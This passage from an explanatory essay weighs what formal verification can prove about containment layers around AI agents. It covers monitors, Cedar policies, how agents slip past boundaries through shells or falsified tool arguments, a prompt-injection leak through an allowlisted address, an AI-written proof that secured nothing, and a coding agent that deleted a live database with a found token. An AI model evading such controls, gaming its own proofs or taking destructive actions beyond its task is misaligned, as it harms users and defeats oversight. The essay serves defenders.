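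The last type accounts for the four vulnerabilities that Kobeissi places inside the verified region. One is the wrong constant in a decompression step. To round the result of a division to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor before dividing. The specification should therefore have contained

(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down,

where d is the number of bits in the compressed value x. It added 1664 instead, which is the right number for the compression formula just above it. For x = 0 and d = 1, the correct result is 0 and the specification gave 832.

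The program itself used the correct formula, and the other three errors weren't in the running code either. One specification left out a mathematical transformation. A lemma (a smaller theorem used in a larger proof) stated that values of up to 4,095 fit in a single bit. The definition of multiplication used x · x instead of x · y, so 3 times 5 came out as 9.

In the decompression code, the program was correct but its specification was wrong, and no checked proof connected the two. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* traces three of the four errors to modules that the default build *admitted*, meaning that the proof assistant accepted their claims without checking them. A setting could turn on checks for the slowest modules, but the company found no script or automated test that used it. Running the missing checks would have exposed the mistake, because the correct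 program would have failed to match the wrong specification.

The multiplication error is different, because the checker would have accepted it anyway. The file hid the definition from the automated solver and stated about forty facts as *axioms*, statements taken as true without proof. The solver had only axioms describing ordinary multiplication, so it could not detect that the definition computed something else.

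Cryspen had replied before Kobeissi's company published these four errors. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, published in February, Cryspen co-founder Bhargavan (2026) acknowledged two bugs in unverified parts of libcrux but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He argued that verified libraries still need reviews and tests, that the company documents which modules it has proved, and that libcrux is a young library not yet ready for general release. He also promised clearer documentation.

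His statement is easier to defend if "verified" means "checked by a computer", since three of the errors were in claims that the default build did not check. But Cryspen's status page listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified, and Bhargavan wrote that every change to the repository must re-verify all the code. Neither fits what Kobeissi found in the build scripts. Posts by Kobeissi's company are openly hostile to Cryspen, so its judgments of motive deserve some caution, but anyone can check the constants and build settings.

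AWS's cryptographic library had the same types of failure, but comparing the two suggests that much of this is avoidable. According to Red Sky Alliance, the AWS project says plainly that its proofs cover only parts of the library, runs the proofs automatically on every change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified for which processors.

Kobeissi's audit method needs only a text editor and ordinary command-line tools. The reviewer:

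1. searches the source and build scripts for code that the proof tools skip or admit;
2. compares the specification with the published standard, paying special attention to constants, missing steps and claimed limits;
3. confirms that the checker really runs on each claim;
4. compares the project's public statements with what the build actually does.

The second step would have caught the 1664, and the third would have caught the false lemma. A reviewer can do all of this without following the proofs, so it is an easy first step for anyone offered a verified sandbox. It would not catch every kind of gap, though. In a later paper, *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examined hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into the proof assistant's language, and built examples that passed the translation without warnings while hiding a security flaw.

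### Timing, outages and overload at AWS

AWS's encryption library s2n had a timing flaw when it was released in 2015. Some encrypted messages contain padding, and the time needed to check a message could depend on the padding's secret length. The s2n developers knew of this problem, so they made the code do extra work to even out the times and added a random delay after errors. In *Lucky Microseconds* (2015), Albrecht and Paterson showed that the extra work did not completely even out the times, and they found a way around the delay. In some settings, an attacker could recover the encrypted text.

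Three outside security evaluations had not prevented the timing attack on s2n. The main published proofs about s2n came later, so the attack was not the failure of a proof. *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024), a paper by the tool's developers, describes how a team from AWS and the company Galois verified the production code by showing that it computes the same function as a mathematical specification. Such a proof would not have ruled out the attack, because it does not cover timing.

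Timing needs a theorem of its own. In 2018, Athanasiou and colleagues, some of them at AWS, published SideTrail, a tool for checking the kind of balancing that s2n attempts. For the same public input x and any two secrets s and t, it tries to prove that

|time(x, s) − time(x, t)| ≤ δ,

where δ is a difference too small for an attacker to use. This is noninterference for an observer with a clock, except that it tolerates small differences. The result depends on how the tool models the time that each instruction takes, so a new environment assumption comes with it.

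AWS now proves a stricter property for some newer cryptographic code. Its slides from May 2026 list 63 proofs about assembly routines, covering correct results, memory safety and *constant-time* behavior (Amazon Web Services, 2026). Constant-time roughly means that secrets do not affect which instructions run or which memory addresses they use. Because the proofs are about assembly code, they do not rely on a compiler to preserve these properties. Bhargavan warns that a compiler can turn carefully written constant-time code into code that branches on a secret, and Cryspen offers no formal guarantee against side channels in the compiled version of libcrux.

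The outage of October 2025 began in DynamoDB, an AWS database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's system for looking up the addresses behind names. AWS keeps its DNS records current with automated software: one program writes plans that list the right addresses, and several copies of another program, called Enactors, apply them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes roughly this sequence:

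1. An Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor finally applied its plan. Its earlier check was now out of date, so an old plan replaced the new one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.

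The automation could not repair the empty record, and engineers had to restore it by hand.

This is a *race condition*, an error that occurs only when events happen in an unlucky order. Formal methods are good at finding such errors. AWS engineers have long modeled their designs in TLA+, a language whose tools can explore every order of events in a small model. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) reports that this uncovered a DynamoDB bug that took 35 steps to produce. But that model covered how DynamoDB copies its data and keeps track of its servers, and AWS's account of the outage mentions no formal model of the DNS automation. The outage is therefore not evidence about the accuracy of the published model, but it shows that a service can fail because of a part that its best-known model leaves out.

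Once the addresses were back, parts of EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, still couldn't recover. A system that manages its physical servers had so much overdue work that tasks timed out before they finished, and the retries added more work. Overload of this kind can continue after its cause has gone. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A brief slowdown makes the requests time out, and each client tries twice more. The server now receives 240 requests a second, most of which time out, so the clients keep retrying even after the server is back to full speed.

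The server in this example may eventually answer every request correctly, so it breaks no rule about correct answers. Newcombe and colleagues report that they did not use formal specifications for this class of problem. They could write down a maximum response time in TLA+, but the underlying disks, operating systems and networks do not guarantee one. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, made a similar point in a 2022 post called "Formal Methods Only Solve Half My Problems". The other half are questions about speed, cost and behavior under load. In *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025), Brooker and Desai call failures like these *metastable* and describe them as a gap in the usual formal models, which deal with what a system may do and whether it eventually does it.

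People often prove a weaker property because the one they want is hard to prove or even express. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a program that pads text to make it line up. One can prove that two lines have five characters each, but five vertical bars may still be much narrower on screen than five capital Ms. "The service stays usable" is also hard to express and prove, and "the agent does no harm" is much harder.

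### How much the counts can show

The combined bug totals from these studies can't alone show that verified code is many times safer than the code around it, because they don't account for how much code of each kind there is. Suppose a library has nine bugs outside the proof and one inside. If 90,000 of its lines are verified and 10,000 are not, the unverified code has 81 times as many bugs per line. If 10,000 lines are verified and 90,000 are not, both parts have one bug per 10,000 lines and the proof has made no visible difference.

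It is hard to establish how much of libcrux is verified. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which takes Kobeissi's side, says that 58.4% of the code for one of libcrux's main algorithms has checked proofs. Even if that figure is right, it covers only that algorithm and not hpke-rs, where some of the nine bugs were. Kobeissi's split of nine to four is therefore weak evidence of how much the proofs reduced the rate of bugs. The list is also still growing, and by April 2026 Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had counted sixteen vulnerabilities in six of Cryspen's projects.

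HACL*, an older verified library that Bhargavan worked on, gives a better comparison. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of code from the verified source, and about 1,800 lines of unverified C, a little over 1% of the total, connect the result to particular machines. Bhargavan reports that the specifications were wrong twice in nine years of use, and that bugs in the connecting code were more common. He doesn't give a total number of bugs, and he is describing his own project, but Fonseca's team found much the same thing in systems built by others. The specifications, shims and tools that contained all sixteen bugs the team found typically came to a few hundred lines.

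A low error count is much weaker evidence of reliability when few people have looked for errors. Csmith tested the optimizing parts of CompCert using six years of processor time and found no errors, which is real evidence that those parts are reliable. Bhargavan said that nobody had found errors in the verified parts of libcrux, but Kobeissi's company then looked for some and soon reported three.

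The counts do not indicate severity either. None of the four errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs changed what the program did, whereas unverified code caused the failures that Signal's users noticed. But an error in a specification or proof checker can cast doubt on every result that depends on it. The flaw in Lean's kernel affected no particular program, but it could have let someone certify a bad one.

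Despite those limits, the studies suggest where to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that ignored the verified code and concentrated on its edges, and these tests could detect thirteen of the sixteen bugs. An attacker should look there too. In the lean-zip experiment, an AI agent that did not know which parts had proofs found a fault in an unverified parser and another in the runtime within a day. That is more worrying than the average number of bugs per line for someone who plans to put a capable agent inside a verified perimeter, because the agent needs only one bug that it can reach.

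## What can be proved about a layer around an AI agent?

An AI model only produces text. An agent acts through an *agentic framework*, such as LangChain or the OpenAI Agents SDK, which is ordinary software that reads the text, works out which tool call it contains, and makes the call. Nobody can yet prove much about how a large AI model will behave, but a framework is conventional code, so the methods of the earlier sections apply to it. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used these methods on a small framework, PocketFlow, to produce what they believe is the first deductive proof about an agentic framework.

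A proof about a layer around an AI agent covers boundary properties, such as "the agent reads files only in this folder". It doesn't cover whether the agent is honest or manipulative, because that depends on what the agent's words mean.

### An AI that may choose any action

Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their program represents the AI as a method that returns a value of type `Action` but has no body. The verifier has no code to examine, so it has to allow for every possible `Action`. Verification researchers call this technique *havoc*.

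Suppose Ana's agent has two types of action, `ReadFile(path)` and `CallTool(name)`. The proof must cover every sequence of these actions, with every path and tool name. Even an AI that has studied the framework's source code and planned an escape can only choose from these actions, and the proof covers all of them.

Real AI models return text, so a parser has to turn the text into an `Action`, and the proof starts after the parser. Even if the parser misreads a request and produces the wrong action, the guarantee covers it because it is still an `Action`. But if the parser ran part of the text as code, the agent could cause effects that the proof does not cover.

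### Boundary events and refinement

A *boundary event* represents, in the formal model, something the framework does to the outside world, such as reading `/work/public/notes.txt`. A refusal counts as an event with no effect. The safety rule applies to events, so the agent can request Ana's tax file any number of times without breaking the rule, as long as the framework never reads the file.

Moon and Varshney write a safety rule as

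Π(s, a, e, s′),

where s is the framework's state before a step, a is the action, e is the event and s′ is the state afterwards. Ana's rule would be "if e reads a file, its path is under `/work/public`". The formula has no place for what a file's contents mean or what someone later does with them, which is why it can express only boundary properties.

A framework's full state includes many details that have nothing to do with safety. Moon and Varshney therefore describe it with two state machines. The abstract machine M has only what the safety rule needs, and the concrete machine I follows the framework's operation more closely. They prove that M is safe and that I *refines* M, which requires three things:

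1. M and I start in matching states.
2. Whenever they are in matching states and I takes a step on some action, M can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state.
3. If M's step obeys M's safety rule, the matching step of I obeys I's safety rule.

Suppose M keeps only a list of the files read and a step count, while I also keeps a history and its place in the workflow. When the agent requests `notes.txt`, I reads the file, extends its history and moves on. M adds the path to its list and increases its step count by 1, so M and I still match. Suppose instead that I has a bug that makes it read the tax file on request. M has no step that reads a file outside the folder, so it cannot match this step, and the proof fails at the second condition.

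### The theorem and its corollary

The soundness theorem applies to machines that have at least one possible step for every action in every state. It has two premises:

- **A1.** Every step of M obeys M's safety rule, for every sequence of actions.
- **A2.** I refines M.

It follows that every step of I obeys I's safety rule, however the AI chooses its actions.

The proof considers any run of I, which starts in a state that matches M's starting state. By the second refinement condition, each step of I has a matching step of M, and these steps form a run of M with exactly the same actions. Every step in M's run is safe by A1, so every step in I's run is safe by the third condition.

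This result is about a state machine. Moon and Varshney add a corollary about the deployed system. If every externally visible effect of the running software is represented by some event of I, then every such effect obeys the safety rule. This condition, called effect exclusivity, is part of the domain knowledge K, like Ana's K1. The theorem establishes only the specification S.

Moon and Varshney's trusted computing base consists of:

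- the safety rule for I;
- the definitions of which states and events of M and I match;
- effect exclusivity;
- the parser and the small shim that pass actions to the verified code;
- Dafny's verifier, and its compiler, which turns the verified program into Python.

The AI, its training and its prompts are not on the list. Neither are Python, the operating system and the hardware, but only because the proof leaves them out, and a fault in any of them could still let the agent bypass the framework. The proof follows the style of IronFleet, one of the systems that Fonseca's team examined. Most of the bugs in that study were in shims, so a reviewer of this framework should probably start with the shims.

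### Four runs on PocketFlow

PocketFlow is a framework of about 100 lines. A developer describes a workflow as a graph, in which each node does some work and then emits an action that determines the next node. Moon and Varshney verified the loop that moves from node to node, for an interface with four types of action. Their safety rule has three parts:

- the agent reads only files whose paths start with the workspace folder;
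- it calls only tools on an approved list;
- it stops after a fixed number of steps.

The first part is a statement about paths, like the check in Ana's file gate. It protects her private files only if something else simplifies the paths and prevents links from leading out of the folder.

In a seven-phase pipeline, two versions of Claude explored the code, wrote much of the specification and proof, and repaired the proof when Dafny rejected it. An AI that can see the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code does, so that even unsafe code would pass. Moon and Varshney therefore added an *information barrier*, in which the step that writes the safety rule receives a trusted template and a description of the interface, but not the code.

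Each specification then had to pass three checks before the final verification attempt. First, Dafny had to parse and type-check it within thirty seconds. Next, the pipeline removed most of the proof's content, and Dafny had to reject the result. Finally, an AI inserted a plausible mistake into the proof, and Dafny had to reject that too.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times, on two workflows, each with and without the barrier. One workflow read files and the other looked up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models process).

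This took little effort compared with AWS's work on the Nitro Isolation Engine, but PocketFlow is also tiny. Moon and Varshney say the real engineering test will be larger frameworks with dozens of types of action. They also ran the compiled Python with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. That is a useful check on the compiler and the shim, but it could not reveal a bypass, because an effect that goes around the framework leaves no event to record.

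### A safety condition that was always true

One of the four proofs was worthless in an important respect, although Dafny accepted it and it passed all three checks. It concerned the workflow that looked up documents. The workflow stored the documents it had read in a list called `docs_read` and was supposed to read only those in `allowed_docs`. The trusted template had neither field. It had `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools` instead, with the condition

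for every t in `tool_calls`, t is in `allowed_tools`.

Because the barrier kept the AI from seeing the code, it used `tool_calls` to stand for the documents. The names were misleading, but the condition correctly required every document read to be on the approved list.

Without the barrier, the AI recognized that `docs_read` was a different field. It left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step, so the list stayed empty. A statement about every item in an empty list is true, just as "every visitor in the book has a pass" is true if the book is empty. The agent could have read any document without making the condition false.

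Moon and Varshney call this *silent abstention*. Their checks missed it because those checks damage structural parts of the proof, such as the step count and the history, and Dafny rejects the damaged version whether or not the safety condition applies to anything. They propose also checking that each condition applies to at least one item in some state the system can reach.

That check would catch an empty list, but not a list that recorded only the first document in each batch. Someone still has to compare the fields in the specification with the real effects of the workflow. The failure is a specification gap, like Ana's wrong folder. One case in four runs is weak evidence of how often AI-written specifications fail this way, but it shows that a proof can pass several automated checks and still leave an agent's most important action unrestricted.

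### Does the guarantee weaken as AI improves?

Moon and Varshney argue that other safety methods depend on properties of the AI that become harder to verify as it becomes more capable, while theirs depends on ordinary code. The conference abstract of *Containment Verification* describes the guarantee as "invariant to model capability over the modeled typed action boundary". This is correct, but only for actions that pass through the boundary as modeled. The theorem covers every sequence of those actions, so a more capable AI cannot break the guarantee by finding a cleverer sequence.

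The corollary is different because it relies on effect exclusivity, and what an agent can reach depends on what it can do. Let M stand here for the effects that pass through the modeled interface, and Reach(x) for all the outside effects that agent x is able to cause. Effect exclusivity for x is then

Reach(x) ⊆ M,

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If agent y can do everything that x can and more, then Reach(x) ⊆ Reach(y). Exclusivity for y therefore implies exclusivity for x, but exclusivity for x does not imply it for y. Ana may have good evidence that last year's agent had no way around the framework, and this year's agent may still find one in the same software.

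Researchers disclosed a Linux flaw called Copy Fail in April 2026. According to Moon and Varshney, it had been in the kernel for nearly a decade and could give an ordinary program full control of a machine. Suppose Ana's framework runs on an affected machine and allows the agent to call a document converter that also has a bug. A weak agent would only convert documents, but a stronger one might construct a file that takes over the converter and then use the kernel flaw to take over the machine. In both cases, the framework would record one permitted tool call and the theorem would be true.

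It is an open question whether effect exclusivity will fail more often as agents improve. Moon and Varshney's experiments don't address this, because they test proofs and send every action through the modeled interface. The lean-zip experiment suggests that current agents can already look for routes that bypass a modeled interface. Better AI can also help defenders find and close these routes, so failures could become more or less common.

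Moon and Varshney rank containment verification as a "universal" guarantee and ordinary sandboxes as merely "empirical", because people test sandboxes rather than prove them correct. But they recommend putting a sandbox under the verified framework to limit the damage from bypasses. In such a system, the sandbox makes effect exclusivity plausible, so the evidence that the agent cannot cause a forbidden effect by any route is only as good as the evidence for the sandbox.

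### Why a general shell command empties the guarantee

Moon and Varshney warn that if a framework offers a general shell, its guarantee "collapses" onto the shell. Suppose Ana adds the action `RunShell(command)` and puts the shell on the list of approved tools. For every command c, the framework now emits the event "called the shell with c". Each of these events satisfies the rule that the agent calls only approved tools, so the proof still succeeds whatever c does.

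The agent can now run `cat /work/private/tax.txt`, which prints the tax file. Even the rule about reading files still holds, because it applies to `ReadFile` events and the shell read the file without producing one. The proof still covers everything the framework does, but the important decisions, such as which file to open, now happen in the shell.

Ana might make the rule reject any command that contains the word "private". The agent could get around this with `cat /work/pri*/tax.txt`, because the shell expands the star and finds the same folder. It could also save a script in the public folder and later run `sh job.sh`, a command that doesn't show what the script does. Reading the script first would help in simple cases, but no checker can decide for every program whether running it would open a particular file. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide for every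 program whether that program will ever stop.

A checker can avoid the problem by accepting only commands whose effects it can fully determine, such as listing the files in one folder. But then Ana has replaced the general shell with a few narrow actions, which is what Moon and Varshney recommend. She should also be wary of actions that only look narrow. `RunTests()` takes no arguments, but an agent that can edit the tests can put any program in them.

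Without a shell, the agent can't do many useful jobs that its developers never planned for. If Ana keeps the shell, she needs a boundary around whatever it runs, and any useful guarantee has to come from that boundary.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Even a perfect interface would leave some rules beyond the reach of software that watches an agent and blocks its actions. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. His monitor observes a program one step at a time and stops it just before a violation. It knows what has happened so far in this run, but not what will happen next or what would have happened in other runs. An enforceable rule must therefore meet three conditions:

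1. It judges each run by itself.
2. If the run so far breaks the rule, no later steps can put things right. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope of a later repair.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are called *safety properties*. They require that some bad thing never happens, and any violation would occur at an identifiable step.

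Schneider's example is "send no messages after reading a file". A monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send a message.

A monitor cannot enforce, by blocking steps, a rule that every customer who pays eventually receives the service. However long a customer has waited, the service might still arrive, so no step ever breaks the rule. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else after payment, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Similarly, a layer around an agent can block a wrong refund but cannot ensure that the agent ever pays a correct one.

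Some safety properties are also unenforceable. For example, "nobody waits more than ten seconds" is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent the violation because it cannot stop time from passing. Later researchers showed that monitors that can insert or hold back actions can enforce somewhat more properties than Schneider's monitors can.

Schneider also stated the assumption behind effect exclusivity. The rule about messages works only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending one, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The monitored program must also be unable to alter the monitor. These two conditions are Anderson's requirements of complete coverage and tamper resistance.

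### Why secrecy needs more than one run

Information flow fails Schneider's first condition. Suppose Ana's agent reads her tax file and then writes to Ben, "See you at three." Whether this reveals anything about her income depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different. Consider two possible agents:

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 writes | three | three |
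| Agent 2 writes | four | three |

Agent 1 reveals nothing about Ana's income. If Ben knows how Agent 2 works, he can tell from the meeting time whether her income is high. When it is high, both agents read the same file and send the same message, so a monitor that sees only that run cannot tell them apart.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) generalizes this distinction. It represents a system T as the set of its possible runs. An ordinary property P, which the paper calls a *trace property*, is a set of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of acceptable systems, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. Noninterference, which AWS proved for its isolation engine, is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs are possible.

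A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter safety property. If it blocks every message the agent tries to send after reading the tax file, the agent's messages cannot reveal the file's contents. This rule also blocks Agent 1's harmless message. Designs such as CaMeL, which control how information flows through an agent's program, are meant to be less restrictive.

Clarkson and Schneider also show that refinement can break confidentiality. They describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a rule that requires this. A second program that always outputs the secret bit is a refinement of the first, since it does only what the first was allowed to do, but it breaks the rule. Refinement preserves every trace property, including safety rules of the form Π, and some hyperproperties. A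 containment proof would need a separate argument for any confidentiality property that refinement can break.

### Cedar and Bedrock AgentCore

AWS uses Cedar, its open-source language for authorization rules, in a permission layer it sells for agents. A Cedar policy specifies who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions. The formal definition in *Cedar* (2024) turns each policy into one expression, and the policy is satisfied when that expression evaluates to true. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` policy is satisfied and no `forbid` policy is. Otherwise it denies the request.

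Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean, the proof assistant from the lean-zip experiment. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, list seven properties that they proved about the model:

- a satisfied `forbid` always leads to denial;
- without a satisfied `permit`, the answer is denial;
- every allowed request satisfies some `permit`;
- the order of the policies makes no difference, and nor do duplicates;
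- Cedar can skip policies that are irrelevant to a request without changing the decision;
- a policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number;
- Cedar's functions always finish.

The code that makes the decisions in practice is a separate program written in Rust. In 2024 the model had 1,673 lines and the Rust program had 15,693. AWS tests whether the two agree by running both on millions of random policies and requests and comparing the answers, with a six-hour session every day for each kind of test. It did not prove that they agree, because the developers judged that the tools for proving things about Rust were not yet good enough. AWS's later proof about the Nitro Isolation Engine covered Rust code, but only code written in μRust, a restricted form of the language.

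The proof work exposed four bugs in the validator, and random testing exposed 21 more in various components. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed, all since fixed. One was in the Rust code for `in`, the operator that decides whether a user belongs to a group. An error there could cause a wrong answer to an access request even though the proofs about the Lean model are correct.

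AWS has also proved results about tools that analyze a policy before anyone uses it. To answer a question like "does this policy deny every request?", such a tool translates the question into a logical formula and passes it to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. Here, a solution is a request that the policy would allow. If none exists, the policy denies every request.

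*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) verifies five analyses that an AWS service uses. The proofs show that the translation into the solver's input is correct. If the solver is also correct, the tool neither misses a real counterexample nor reports a false one. Once the framework was in place, modeling and proving all five analyses took one working day. A demonstration tool built on them found possible mistakes in the policies of three of eight example applications.

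Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents, and its Policy feature applies Cedar to their tool calls. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a preview on 2 December 2025, and the feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) says AWS added Guardrails, its content filters, to Policy in June. Guardrails judges what text means, so the proofs about Cedar do not show that the filters' judgments are right.

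AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a design similar to Moon and Varshney's and advises users to treat the AI as an untrusted actor. The agent's calls pass through a gateway, which uses Cedar to check each one and denies any that no policy permits. The gateway also omits tools that the policies would always deny from the list the agent sees.

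### What a Cedar decision takes on trust

Cedar's proofs apply to any set of policies, so they cannot show that a particular set is the right one. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy meant to enforce it tests whether the amount is less than 500. Cedar therefore denies a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. This mistake makes the policy too strict, but typing `5000` instead of `500` would make it allow refunds well over the limit.

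Administrators can also describe a rule in English and have an AI translate it into Cedar. AWS then checks that the policy refers to real tools and looks for logical errors. In one of AWS's examples, a rule requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, so it can never allow anything. In another, one policy permits small refunds for Gold customers and a second forbids them, so the first has no effect.

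The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In an AWS example, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone changes the exclusion to apply only to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition loosens the policy, although it looks like a restriction, and an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The tool reports that the new version is more permissive, but it cannot determine whether the administrator wanted that.

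In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook of AWS worries about an agent that is "technically authorised to do something its designers never intended", and says that formal verification eliminates this risk. Verification can eliminate it only for intentions that someone has written down as formal properties. If the administrator never states that refunds above $500 are forbidden, a policy with a $5,000 limit can pass every check for contradictions and conflicts.

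The data in a request needs as much care as the policy. AWS distinguishes facts that come from a signed-in user's access token, such as the customer's tier, from arguments that the AI supplies. The AI cannot alter the token. But one of AWS's own examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and it takes the order date from the tool call, which the AI fills in. The policy denies the refund if

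order date + 90 < today.

Suppose today is day 200 and the customer placed the order on day 0. With the true date, the condition is 90 < 200, so Cedar denies the refund. If the agent enters day 150, through error or deception, the condition becomes 240 < 200. This is false, so the `forbid` policy no longer applies, and a $400 refund goes through under the `permit` policy for amounts below $500. Cedar has evaluated both policies correctly. To make the rule effective, the refund service must check the date against its own records, or the gateway must get the date from a source that the agent cannot influence.

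Missing or malformed data can cause errors, and Cedar ignores any policy whose evaluation produces one. Ignoring a `permit` can only make the decision stricter, but ignoring a `forbid` may let through the request it was meant to stop. The validator rules out type errors if requests have the expected form. For other errors, such as numbers that grow too large, the presentation *Lean* lists an analysis called `verifyNeverErrors`, which checks that a policy never produces an error.

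Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests. If a policy limits each refund to $500, Cedar would allow two refunds of $400. A limit on the total works only if something outside Cedar tracks the total and supplies it with each request. Similarly, Cedar could enforce Schneider's rule about sending messages after reading a file only if something outside it supplied whether the agent had read one.

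AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* specifies that the feature intercepts traffic through AgentCore gateways. If Ana's agent also has a shell with internet access and a password for the refund service, it can contact the service directly, and Cedar won't check the request.

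## Can an agent do harm using only permitted actions?

Suppose Ana runs an online shop and removes her refund agent's shell access. The agent can now pay customers only through the gateway, so effect exclusivity holds. The policy limits each refund to $500, and someone has proved that no larger refund gets through. One night the agent issues forty refunds of $499 to people who are owed nothing. The policy permits every one of these refunds, and the shop loses $19,960.

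Each refund was a *permitted action*, meaning one that the perimeter's rules allow, whatever its consequences. The theorem limits each refund to 500 dollars, so n refunds can total at most 500n dollars, but nothing limits the number of refunds.

Ana can repair this with a daily cap. If the gateway gets the running total from the shop's own records, it can enforce

paid today + this refund ≤ $5,000.

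Ten refunds of $499 come to $4,990, and after that the gateway refuses any refund above $10. The cap is still a boundary property, and Ana can add more rules of this kind, such as requiring that each refund match a real order that hasn't already been refunded and not exceed the price paid.

Suppose ten customers now write that their lamps arrived broken, and five of them are lying. All ten requests meet every rule. The only difference is whether the lamp is really broken, and the gateway has no record of that. Ana wants the agent to refund only customers who are owed money, but no rule at the gateway can decide who they are. The cap limits how much she can lose to a wrong refund.

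### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm with permissions it properly holds when someone else directs how it uses them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler recorded statistics in a file in a system folder, so the operating system let the compiler write to any file in that folder. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

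The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own license for the folder and the authority of whoever started it. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for each file. Hardy calls such a program a *confused deputy*.

Tymshare first gave the compiler a way to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the *capability*, a token that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one on.

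An AI agent is easier to confuse than the compiler, which received the file name separately, as a file name. The agent's model receives Ana's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text. If the email contains instructions, the model may follow them with Ana's authority. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*.

### A leak through an approved address

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and that code may contact only the internet addresses on an *allowlist*. The list includes the address of Anthropic's programming interface, because the product cannot work without it.

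Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes a leak that someone outside the company reported. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and sent other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The perimeter let the files through because the destination was on its allowlist, and the company writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

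Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" instead of a filter on destinations, because approving an address makes every function behind it available. In this case, those functions included uploading files to any Anthropic account.

The repair made the rule more specific, so software inside the virtual machine now passes a request to Anthropic only if the request carries the session token issued to that machine. Anthropic put the check inside the machine because its servers cannot tell a Cowork request from any other customer's.

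This closes one leak, but Ana would have to do similar work for every address on her list. A code-hosting site, a shared drive and an email service all let users send data to other people, and the owners of these services can add functions after she has approved them. She may not find out about a leak afterwards. Anthropic warns that when injected text has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized request.

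### Valid credentials

Agents have also done damage with no attacker involved. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and in April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing routine work in a test environment. The agent found a mismatched credential, tried to fix the problem, and sent a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, to delete a storage volume.

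*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. The agent had found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's machine. The token was valid, so Railway's interface carried out the request as it would for any automated script. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the token was intended for a limited function but gave access to the customer's whole account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment.

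Rental companies could not see recent bookings for hours, and early reports described months of missing data. Railway later recovered all the data. Crane published a "confession" in which the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. A model generates such text afterwards, when asked, so it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. The token's scope is better evidence because Railway confirms it.

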